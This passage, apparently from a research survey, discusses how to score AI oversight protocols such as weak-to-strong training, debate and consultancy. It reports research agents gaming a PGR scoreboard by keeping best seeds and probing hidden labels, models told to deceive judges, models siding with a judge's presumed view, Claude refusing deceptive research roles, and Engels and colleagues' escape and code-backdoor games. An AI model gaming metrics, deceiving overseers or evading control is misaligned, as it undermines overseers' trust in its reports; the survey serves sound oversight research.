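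The ratio also needs its own confidence interval, because an interval for the student's accuracy ignores the uncertainty in the gap. One method is to draw a random sample of the test questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculate all three scores and the ratio on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Keeping all attempts at a question together when sampling accounts for the correlation that Kenton and colleagues describe. This method does not account for differences between training runs, which researchers can estimate only by training each model more than once.

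Some tasks have too small a gap for PGR to be worth calculating. EleutherAI in effect set a minimum gap by leaving out the four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect, but a useful minimum would be considerably higher. If the gain has a standard error of one point, the standard error of PGR is at least roughly ten points when the gap is ten points, and about fifty when the gap is two. Researchers should choose the minimum before they see the student's scores. Otherwise, they could use it to drop tasks on which their method failed. More tasks will fall below the minimum as models improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) notes that benchmarks already need curation for each model, because tasks become easier as models become more capable.

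*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) avoids the division by using the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. This number stays stable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling model. However, it penalizes a student for being right where the ceiling model is wrong, and it doesn't show how much of the original gap the student has closed.

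### Research agents that maximize PGR

PGR is also a convenient target for automated research because it is a single number that a computer can calculate. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR on a dataset of human preferences between chat responses. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Each agent could run its own experiments, share findings with the others and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

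Part of that improvement may have come from the scoring. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set was no longer truly held out. Wen and colleagues describe agents that trained with many random seeds and kept the best-scoring run. Others worked out the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether PGR went up. On a mathematics dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, says that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions would have helped only if the limit had been around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

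Tests on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat data to mathematics and programming, adjusting only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it about doubled the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming, a failure that its PGR on the chat data did not indicate. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

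Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the only large model they tested, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had closed most of the gap between two small models, but here it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's own preferences, which the method needs to correct the weak labels. They tried only one simple way of asking for them, so the trial is weak evidence on whether a better version would work.

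## The case for scoring whether the honest side wins

If a developer uses a judge's verdicts as rewards, the model's incentive to be honest depends on how much more approval it gets for telling the truth than for lying. Judge accuracy doesn't isolate this difference, because accuracy also depends on how often today's models tell the truth, which training may change.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish between a protocol's ability to catch a model that says something false and its ability to make honesty the model's best policy during training. Judging the second requires comparing the rewards for honesty and dishonesty. Irving and colleagues were in effect predicting the result of that comparison when they hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

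The invented experiment shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose the model earns a reward whenever the judge accepts its answer.

| Invented condition | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of being correct |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Judge, answer only | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Judge, answer and explanation | 99% | 85% | 14 points |
| Judge, answer and critique | 83% | 50% | 33 points |
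| Expert | 92% | 8% | 84 points |

The judge was slightly more accurate with the explanation than with the critique. But compared with no help, the explanation weakens the incentive to be correct, while the critique strengthens it considerably. A developer planning to train on the verdicts should prefer the critique.

These figures are flawed because the correct and wrong answers belong to different questions. If the model makes its mistakes on hard questions, where the judge is also less sure, part of the advantage comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than from the protocol. A cleaner test has the same model argue for both answers to the same question, as debate and random consultancy do.

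### Win rates and Elo ratings

In debate, a model's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each pair of models debate every question twice, swapping sides, and average the results. Argument length and speaking order also need to be controlled. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge preferred longer arguments, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that when debaters took turns, the judge clearly favored the second speaker in five of six pairings.

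When a model debates a copy of itself, its overall win rate doesn't show how often the judge picks the true answer. One copy wins each debate and the other loses, so the model's win rate is 50% whatever the judge does. If the judge picks the true answer in 80 debates out of 100, the honest side's win rate is 80%. If the judge is fooled in 80 of them, the honest side's win rate drops to 20%, but the overall rate is still 50%. Researchers therefore have to split the results by side, which requires the answer key. The honest side's win rate in self-play then equals the judge's accuracy.

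Consultancy is different because the consultant has no opponent. A judge could believe honest consultants 95% of the time and dishonest ones 90% of the time. Both win rates would be high, but the honest consultants' rate would be only five percentage points higher.

Win rates between different models depend on who played whom. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, turns them into a single scale. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

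1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated debater's expected win rate to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. Researchers collect win rates from many pairings and compute the ratings that best predict them. Because only differences between ratings matter, they also have to choose a zero point. Khan and colleagues gave an ordinary Claude 2.1 debater a rating of zero, so a rating of 141 in their tournament can't be compared with a 141 in another study.

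A model's overall rating measures how persuasive it is, averaged over true and false answers, and calculating it doesn't require an answer key. To find out whether arguing for the truth helps, Khan and colleagues treated the honest and dishonest versions of each model as separate players, giving one a rating for arguing the correct answer and the other a rating for arguing the incorrect answer. The difference between the two ratings measures the advantage of arguing the correct answer. If the difference is 200 points, the rating formula predicts that the honest version will beat the dishonest version 76% of the time.

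The ratings only express judge accuracy in another unit, but researchers can use them to test whether the honest side's advantage grows or shrinks as debaters become more persuasive. Future models will presumably be more persuasive than today's, so the direction of this trend may matter more than current accuracy.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness without training any debaters. They took four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and mainly used best-of-N, in which the debater writes up to 32 versions of its argument and another model picks the one most likely to convince the judge. For some debaters, a model also critiqued the draft argument, and the debater revised it in response. This produced 20 debaters of varying skill, which competed in a tournament on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read.

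Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions, three different model judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, by contrast, as consultants became more persuasive, the dishonest ones gained more than the honest ones, and judges became less accurate.

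The opposite trends were an encouraging early result for debate, but the consultancy trend may be partly due to the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A judge that agrees this readily will do badly whenever a consultant lies well. The paper also describes the debate trend as ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those based on GPT-4.

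Khan and colleagues then recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, selecting them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, so as not to select on the true answers. With the most persuasive debaters, the judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for consultancy and 60% for unaided people. Debate and consultancy used the same 47 questions, but the unaided test used a different 24 because nobody could judge the same question twice. The gain over unaided judgment is therefore less exact than the gain over consultancy.

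In two thirds of the debates that people misjudged, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter. In about three quarters of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. More skill should therefore help an honest debater win, but a more skillful dishonest consultant can still hide the evidence.

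A follow-up with less persuasive debaters partly supported the trend. People judged debates less accurately when the debaters were Claude 2.1 (rated 79) or GPT-3.5 (rated −60) instead of GPT-4-Turbo (rated 141). But accuracy was very similar with the two weaker debaters, even though their ratings differed by 139 points. The ratings came from model judges, so they measure skill at convincing models, and Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models are probably persuaded by different things.

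The verified quotations also helped the honest side. When the researchers removed them, model judges became less accurate because the dishonest side could make things up more easily. In earlier trials on exam questions, where there was no hidden text to quote, Claude 2 was no more accurate after reading a debate between GPT-4 models than without one. The results therefore support only the claim that the honest side wins when a judge can check the evidence.

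### Training debaters to win

Picking the best of 16 arguments is a mild form of optimization, and a model trained on a judge's verdicts has much more opportunity to learn what fools the judge. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 with reinforcement learning on the same kind of story questions. Two copies each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The winner's reward was the gap between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, and the loser's penalty was the same amount. Training made the debaters more persuasive, and choosing the best of several arguments increased the gain.

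The judge was training on the true answers at the same time, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge that trained on the same questions but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had not simply learned to guess better. But for any given version of the judge, Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' Elo ratings and accuracy, so the improvement seems to have come from the judge getting better rather than the debaters.

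Radhakrishnan also looked at debates between unequal opponents. Accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater, though less so after the judge was trained. Self-play hides this weakness because the two sides are always equally skilled. A protocol that works only between equals could fail if a model were much better at defending falsehoods than at exposing them.

Arnesen and colleagues found a link between debating skill and the judge's accuracy. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate against itself before a judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo adjusted to give realistic probabilities. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's answer at the end of the debate, regardless of whether that answer was true. During training, the model's win rate against earlier and later versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the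 judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 0.000001).

Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but no more informative. The judge sided with the consultant in 36% of cases at first and in 50% by the end, but it became no more accurate.

The transcripts suggest why. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, whereas consultants quoted less, and almost everything consultants quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This is what one would expect if the consultants had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

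Four points is a small gain from a large increase in persuasiveness, and the experiment covers one small model and one type of question. Still, the experiment is better evidence of what happens when models are rewarded for winning than the best-of-N results are. In the later study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge reads a critique of the trained model's solution, and the debate has no assigned sides.

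### From Elo gaps to predictions

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) uses Elo ratings to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed when a model is much stronger than its overseer. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to escape it. In its version of debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. The other games are Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden killer; Backdoor Code, in which the Guard looks for sabotage in a program; and Wargames, which simulates an AI trying to escape from its developer.

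The calculation has several steps:

- Every model plays every other model in both roles, and each receives one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini.
- The researchers plot these ratings against each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. They treat this score as a measure of general ability.
- They fit a line to each set of points. In principle the line can be flat at both ends, because very weak models can't play the game at all and very strong ones may already play it perfectly.
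- For a Guard and a Houdini that differ by a given amount in general ability, they read the two game ratings off the lines and put them into the Elo formula.

Oversight can also be done in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If one big step would succeed 50% of the time and two smaller steps would each succeed 80% of the time, the two steps are better because both would succeed 64% of the time.

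In debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that extra ability helps the overseer more than the model being overseen. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more from ability than the Guards did. But the stronger models gained by writing working backdoors more often, and were no better at hiding the ones that worked. A rating can therefore rise because a model has become more competent, even if it has not become more deceptive.

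For a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of stages, the predicted chance of success is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who flips a coin gets half of all debates right, so debate's rate is less than two points better than chance, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Elasky and colleagues correctly say that debate had the highest success rate of the four, but this does not show that debate is the most effective protocol.

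The prediction also extends beyond the data, since the models in the experiment ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena and no pair was 400 points apart. The debate ratings used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one of these, neither judges nor debaters improved much with ability. The particular percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the method is useful because it requires researchers to state how oversight should change as models improve.

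### The agent score difference

Win rates work well for debate, but comparing debate with other protocols requires a score that applies to all of them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose the agent score difference (ASD), which can be built from a single question with two possible answers.

First, the model argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability, p(T). Then, in a fresh session, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability, p(F). The model's score in each session is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer it defended. ASD is the difference between the two scores:

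ASD = log p(T) − log p(F)

Suppose the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6. Using natural logarithms, ASD is −0.22 − (−0.51) = 0.29. A positive ASD means the model scores higher by being honest, zero means honesty makes no difference, and a negative ASD means it scores higher by lying. A judge who always trusts the model gives both answers a probability of 1, so ASD is zero.

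The two probabilities in this example add up to 1.4, which is possible because they come from separate conversations, and the judge in each never hears the argument from the other. The example also shows how much ASD can differ from accuracy. This judge leans toward whatever the model says, so under random consultancy it would be right only half the time, even though the model does better by telling the truth.

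In simultaneous debate, where identical debaters write their arguments at the same time, the two sessions become one. Each copy defends one answer, and the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy the researchers are scoring. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the dishonest copy must get the remaining 0.2. So p(F) = 1 − p(T), and

ASD = log p(T) − log(1 − p(T))

which is 1.39 in this case. ASD now depends only on how strongly the judge believes the truth, so it is another way of scoring the judge. In a debate where the sides take turns, the transcript may change depending on whether the honest copy speaks first, and the shortcut fails. It also fails for consultancy. (It does hold for a judge working alone, because there is no argument to change the judge's mind.)

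Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that earlier studies were wrong to compare judge accuracy between debate and consultancy, because accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the researchers assume the consultant will lie. ASD instead measures what the consultant would gain from lying. ASD also gives a meaningful baseline for the unaided judge. Without any arguments, a model earns the most by giving whichever answer the judge already favors, so ASD measures how much the model would gain from telling the truth, given the judge's existing beliefs.

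The experiment used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge was GPT-4o mini. The arguments came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and from DeepSeek-V3 without one. Logarithms become infinite if the judge gives an answer a probability of zero, so the reported results use squared errors instead. This version simplifies to 2 × (p(T) − p(F)), with a maximum of 2.

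| Protocol in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' experiment | ASD |
| --- | ---: |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate came out slightly ahead. For simultaneous debate and the unaided judge, these scores can be converted back into average probabilities. The unaided judge assigned the true answer a probability of about 81% on average, and debate raised this to about 85%. With 100 questions and one judge, this difference is only weak evidence that debate helps. Neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking seemed to matter.

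The low score for consultancy is harder to attribute to chance. A model trained through consultancy would have less reason to be truthful than one trained to agree with the judge's own guess. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute the low score to the conversation, because the main difference between consultancy and one-sided argument is that the judge can ask questions in consultancy. But only the consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, and this instruction may explain some of the gap.

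### Will the advantage grow with ability?

To see whether arguing for the truth will still score better when models are more persuasive, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add a measure of the model's skill, the Expected Agent Score. It is the model's average score over both sides, weighted by how likely the model is to argue for each. The weights can be equal, as in random consultancy, or higher for the side that scores better. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the model argues for the truth 57% of the time under the standard setting of their formula. The Expected Agent Score is then 0.57 × (−0.22) + 0.43 × (−0.51), or about −0.35.

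A protocol looks promising if models with a higher Expected Agent Score also have a higher ASD. This held for all versions of debate and for one-sided argument, but consultancy showed no consistent pattern. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this supports Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters make truth more rewarding.

For simultaneous debate, though, the link is partly automatic, because both scores are calculated from the judge's belief in the true answer. If that belief rises from 0.6 to 0.8, ASD rises from 0.41 to 1.39 and the Expected Agent Score from −0.67 to −0.50, whether or not the debaters have become more skilled. The Elo ratings used by Khan and colleagues avoid this problem because they come from debates against other models, on different questions from those used to measure accuracy. The trend would be weak evidence in any case, because the ASD experiment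 had only five sets of agents.

Average ASD can also hide rare questions on which lying scores very well, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too.

### Models told to lie

Nearly all of these scores come from models that researchers instructed to defend a false answer. A model that lies badly can make a protocol look better than it is, as GPT-4's clumsy lies in the 2023 consultancies suggested. Khan and colleagues give the extreme case: if the dishonest debater always conceded, the judge would be right every time even though the protocol had achieved nothing.

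This problem ended a project at New York University. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how the researchers, who wanted a realistic gap in expertise, asked people with no programming experience what a piece of code would output. Each person chose between two answers with the help of two debaters or one consultant. Five people judged ten debates and ten consultancies in each of two pilots.

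| Judges' accuracy in the NYU pilots | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Easier code, GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder code, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The dishonest models' lies were so unconvincing that consultancy's win over debate should not be taken at face value. In the first pilot, no dishonest consultant fooled anyone. One consultant, asked to justify a wrong answer, resorted to talking about metaphor and abstract logic. A debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Claude refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading the judge, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest side also made more mistakes on them. The researchers also gave the dishonest models a doctored record of the program running, which helped only slightly.

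According to the postmortem, this is not a negative result for debate. If people with no knowledge of programming can see through nearly every dishonest consultant, the experiment lacks the danger that debate is meant to guard against. Other studies can check for this problem by reporting how often the dishonest consultant wins. If that figure is close to zero, a high ASD or honest win rate mostly shows that the model can't lie convincingly. The experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues pass this check, since dishonest consultants often succeeded in both.

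Carro and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that arguing for a false answer is not the same as lying. A model that believes the false answer is arguing sincerely, and may argue just as well as an honest opponent. To separate belief from truth, they used questions with no correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their views and kept the 145 questions on which each model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

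Carro and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating for arguing in line with its stated view and another for arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their stated views. This fits the idea that insincere arguments are less persuasive, and it implies that a model told to defend a falsehood may be a weaker opponent than one that believes it.

Debaters may also win more often when defending their own opinions because the judge shares those opinions, however sincere the debaters sound. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, it rated the insincere ones as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The models may therefore be quite capable of arguing against their beliefs, and may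 lose when they do so because the judge disagrees with them.

When Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with the models, the models often chose to defend the judge's presumed opinion instead of their own. They rarely changed sides without that description. The models had been instructed to persuade but not trained on the judge's verdicts, and they already picked the side that seemed likely to win. This supports the basic argument for measuring incentives, since a model's current honesty may not last once something else is rewarded more.

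The honest side's win rate would be a more trustworthy measure if the dishonest debaters were better at deceiving. The postmortem suggests using models without the usual training against deception, or deliberately training models to mislead. Training debaters to win, as Arnesen and colleagues did, also helps because the model gets practice at defending wrong answers. But a small trained model may miss strategies that a stronger one would find. One of these is the obfuscated argument, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as a dishonest argument that is easy to produce but that the opponent can't refute efficiently. If no debater in an experiment can construct such arguments, the win rate won't show whether the protocol could withstand them.

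An honest side can win and still do harm. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can choose which true statements to make, how to frame them and in what order to reveal them. The debater can thereby influence what the judge learns about other matters while leading the judge to the correct verdict. Win rates and ASD would both count such a debate as a success, so they recommend examining what the transcript conveys as well as who won.

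## The case for scoring changes of belief and confidence

In the invented experiment, the explanation raised the number of correct verdicts from 720 to 738. If the same judge gave both sets of verdicts, this gain of 18 could come from 63 corrected mistakes and 45 new ones, or from as many as 115 corrected and 97 new. Accuracy is the same either way because it is calculated only from the final verdicts, not from what the judge believed before. But the protocol is more suspect if the judge abandons 97 right answers, since a model that argued more skillfully for wrong answers might turn the small gain into a loss.

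A verdict also doesn't show how sure the judge is. A developer who can afford to have experts check a tenth of the verdicts would want to send them the doubtful ones, so the judge has to be able to tell which those are. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes part of the goal as a judge who is calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes.

Probabilities are also useful as training rewards. Arnesen and colleagues tried several ways of turning a model judge's opinion into a reward for debaters. The simplest recorded only which of two speeches the judge found more convincing, so a small difference counted as much as a large one. Debaters rewarded using the logarithm of the judge's probability beat debaters trained with this simple reward in 67% of matchups, and those rewarded using the log-odds beat them in 71%. Using the probability itself worked slightly better than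 either. These win rates measure persuasiveness, so they show that probabilities made the training more effective but don't show that the debaters became more truthful.

### Three ways to score a probability

Calibration error measures how far judges' stated confidence is from how often they are right. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin.

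The Brier score and the log score grade each verdict separately. If p is the judge's confidence in a verdict, and y is 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log score = average of log₂(probability given to the true answer)

Lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better. On a question with two answers, a judge who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −1.

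Both scores are strictly proper, which means judges get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts that Brier, when proposing his score, pointed out that forecasters could not game it. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the expected penalty for misreporting under the Brier score as (q − p)², where p is the true probability and q the reported one. A judge who is 70% sure but claims to be certain therefore worsens their expected score by 0.09.

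Suppose three judges each give 100 verdicts and get 75 right.

| Invented judge | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A | 75% every time | 0 | 0.188 | −0.81 |
| B | 95% every time | 0.20 | 0.228 | −1.14 |
| C | 90% on 50 verdicts (45 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0.165 | −0.72 |

Judges A and B are equally accurate, but B is overconfident. Each correct verdict adds 0.0025 to B's Brier total and 0.0625 to A's, but each wrong one adds 0.9025 to B's and 0.5625 to A's. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so under it B does worse than someone who always says 50%, while under the Brier score B does slightly better. A single wrong verdict given with complete certainty also makes the log score infinite, which is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used squared errors for ASD.

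In the 2023 debates about science-fiction stories, Michael and colleagues ranked the human judges on a leaderboard by log score, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. The interface showed judges the score their current probabilities would earn if each answer were correct. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in human consultancy, GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy. They scored below −1 in those three settings even though they were right 74% to 80% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds lowered their scores by at most about 0.2 points, so without it they would still have averaged close to −1, because confident mistakes cancelled nearly everything they gained by being right more often than chance.

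Calibration error was 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy. Some of this error is noise, because the share of correct verdicts in a small bin varies by chance. If the verdicts fell evenly into five bins, even perfectly calibrated judges would have shown an error of about 0.06 over the 154 debates and 0.07 over the 96 consultancies. Allowing for this noise, debate still had the lower error. But judges were overconfident at the top of the scale in every setting. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

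### Calibrated but uninformative

A judge can have no calibration error and still be useless. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One correctly forecasts a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry days, while the other says 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of practically zero, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Similarly, a debate judge who always gives each answer 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the developer tell which answer is right.

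The Brier score can distinguish them because it is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct verdicts. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes remain among verdicts with the same stated confidence. With calibration first, the sums for judges A, B and C are 0 + 0.1875, 0.04 + 0.1875 and 0 + 0.165. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that the same kind of split works for every proper scoring rule, including the log score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes a further split between the forecaster's ability to discriminate between cases and the uncertainty of the events.

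The split is useful because the two faults need different remedies. A developer with enough past verdicts can replace B's 95% with 75% and remove the calibration part entirely. No similar correction would help A, whose refinement part is just as large, because A gives no sign of which verdicts are weak. C does, and is more useful for that reason. When a protocol lowers the refinement part, the judge has learned something that a simple correction of the numbers could not supply, so a study that reports only calibration error omits the more valuable part.

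### Corrected and corrupted judges

To measure changes of belief, researchers ask judges for a verdict before and after the protocol. They count judges who moved from wrong to right (corrected) separately from those who moved from right to wrong (corrupted). The gain in accuracy is the share of judges corrected minus the share corrupted.

Carro and colleagues used this design in their 2026 study of 507 human judges. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half answered correctly. All participants then chose between two specific statements, for instance that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and gave up,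 and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, they either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended one statement, and then answered again. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

| Human judges in Carro and colleagues' study | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Number of judges | 92 | 80 |
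| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Corrected (wrong to right) | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Corrupted (right to wrong) | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but this test compares judges' answers with their own earlier ones, not debate with consultancy. The 2.5-point drop in accuracy with consultancy understates its effect on judges, because 34 of the 80 changed their verdict, 16 for the better and 18 for the worse.

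The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The two groups are therefore better compared by the share of initially wrong judges who were corrected and the share of initially right judges who were corrupted. Debate corrected 35% and corrupted 11%, while consultancy corrected 41% and corrupted 44%. A single consultant was thus about as good as a debate at correcting mistaken judges, but it corrupted correct judges about as often as it corrected mistaken ones.

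These rates are also evidence that the rise in accuracy after debate didn't come from people simply guessing again. Accuracy before the debate was below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again would probably have raised it. But it would also have changed right and wrong answers at about the same rate. The debate results don't show this pattern, though the consultancy results roughly do.

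Most of the gain came from judges with false general beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with true beliefs. Neither change was significant by itself, and the first group had more room to improve. Still, the balance of prior beliefs matters, because a study that used the same debates but recruited mostly misinformed judges would have reported a much larger gain.

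In a further condition, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a different statement on the same topic after the debate, to see whether they had revised their general belief or only learned one fact. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which was not significantly above chance, so the evidence that corrections carry over to related questions is suggestive at best.

The clearest case of an average hiding what happened comes from a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which Carro and colleagues instructed to hold either the true or the false general belief.

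| Accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Before | After |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Debate, all judgments | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Debate, true general belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Debate, false general belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Consultancy, all judgments | 51.5% | 48.0% |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 11.0% | 21.0% |

The totals barely moved under either protocol. Consultancy pulled both groups toward 50%, as expected of a judge that often defers to whoever is speaking. Debate pushed each group further toward the belief it started with. The debate shifts in the table are small enough to be chance, but they were larger, and significant, when the final question concerned a related statement. But debate improved both groups when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Carro and colleagues also warn that their instructions told the models both to answer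 from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some of the movement may reflect how each model resolved that conflict rather than how persuasive it found the arguments.

### Judges with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Many people had already made up their minds about it, whereas people who know little about mirror life have few beliefs to defend. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether 121 claims were true, including one comparing homemade and surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

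The losses under consultancy came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. They gave up a right answer in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debate sessions. Skeptics improved with both protocols, and debate's lead among them could be due to chance. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. Debate's main advantage in both studies was that judges were less likely to abandon right answers. This agreement is encouraging because the subjects were so different. However, each participant in the COVID-19 study judged several claims, so its 896 sessions are not independent observations.

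Rahman and colleagues also measured whether confidence moved toward the truth, with a score that rises when a judge becomes surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one. With debate, the score rose by about 15 points among both skeptics and people with mainstream views. With consultancy, it rose by 7 among skeptics (not a significant change) and fell by 13 in the mainstream group. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. A judge who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so debate judges did only slightly better than that and consultancy judges did worse, even though they were right 60% of the time. Judges were overconfident with both protocols, especially when their stated confidence was above 80%.

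### Confidence that rises without accuracy

One objection to scoring changes in confidence is that persuasion often makes people surer whether or not they are right. In the consultancies of Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 6 points before the consultancy and by 25 afterward. With debate, the gap shrank from 17 points to 10. As with consultancy, the gap widened in another condition, where small groups of judges discussed the debate they had just read. Their confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 while their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

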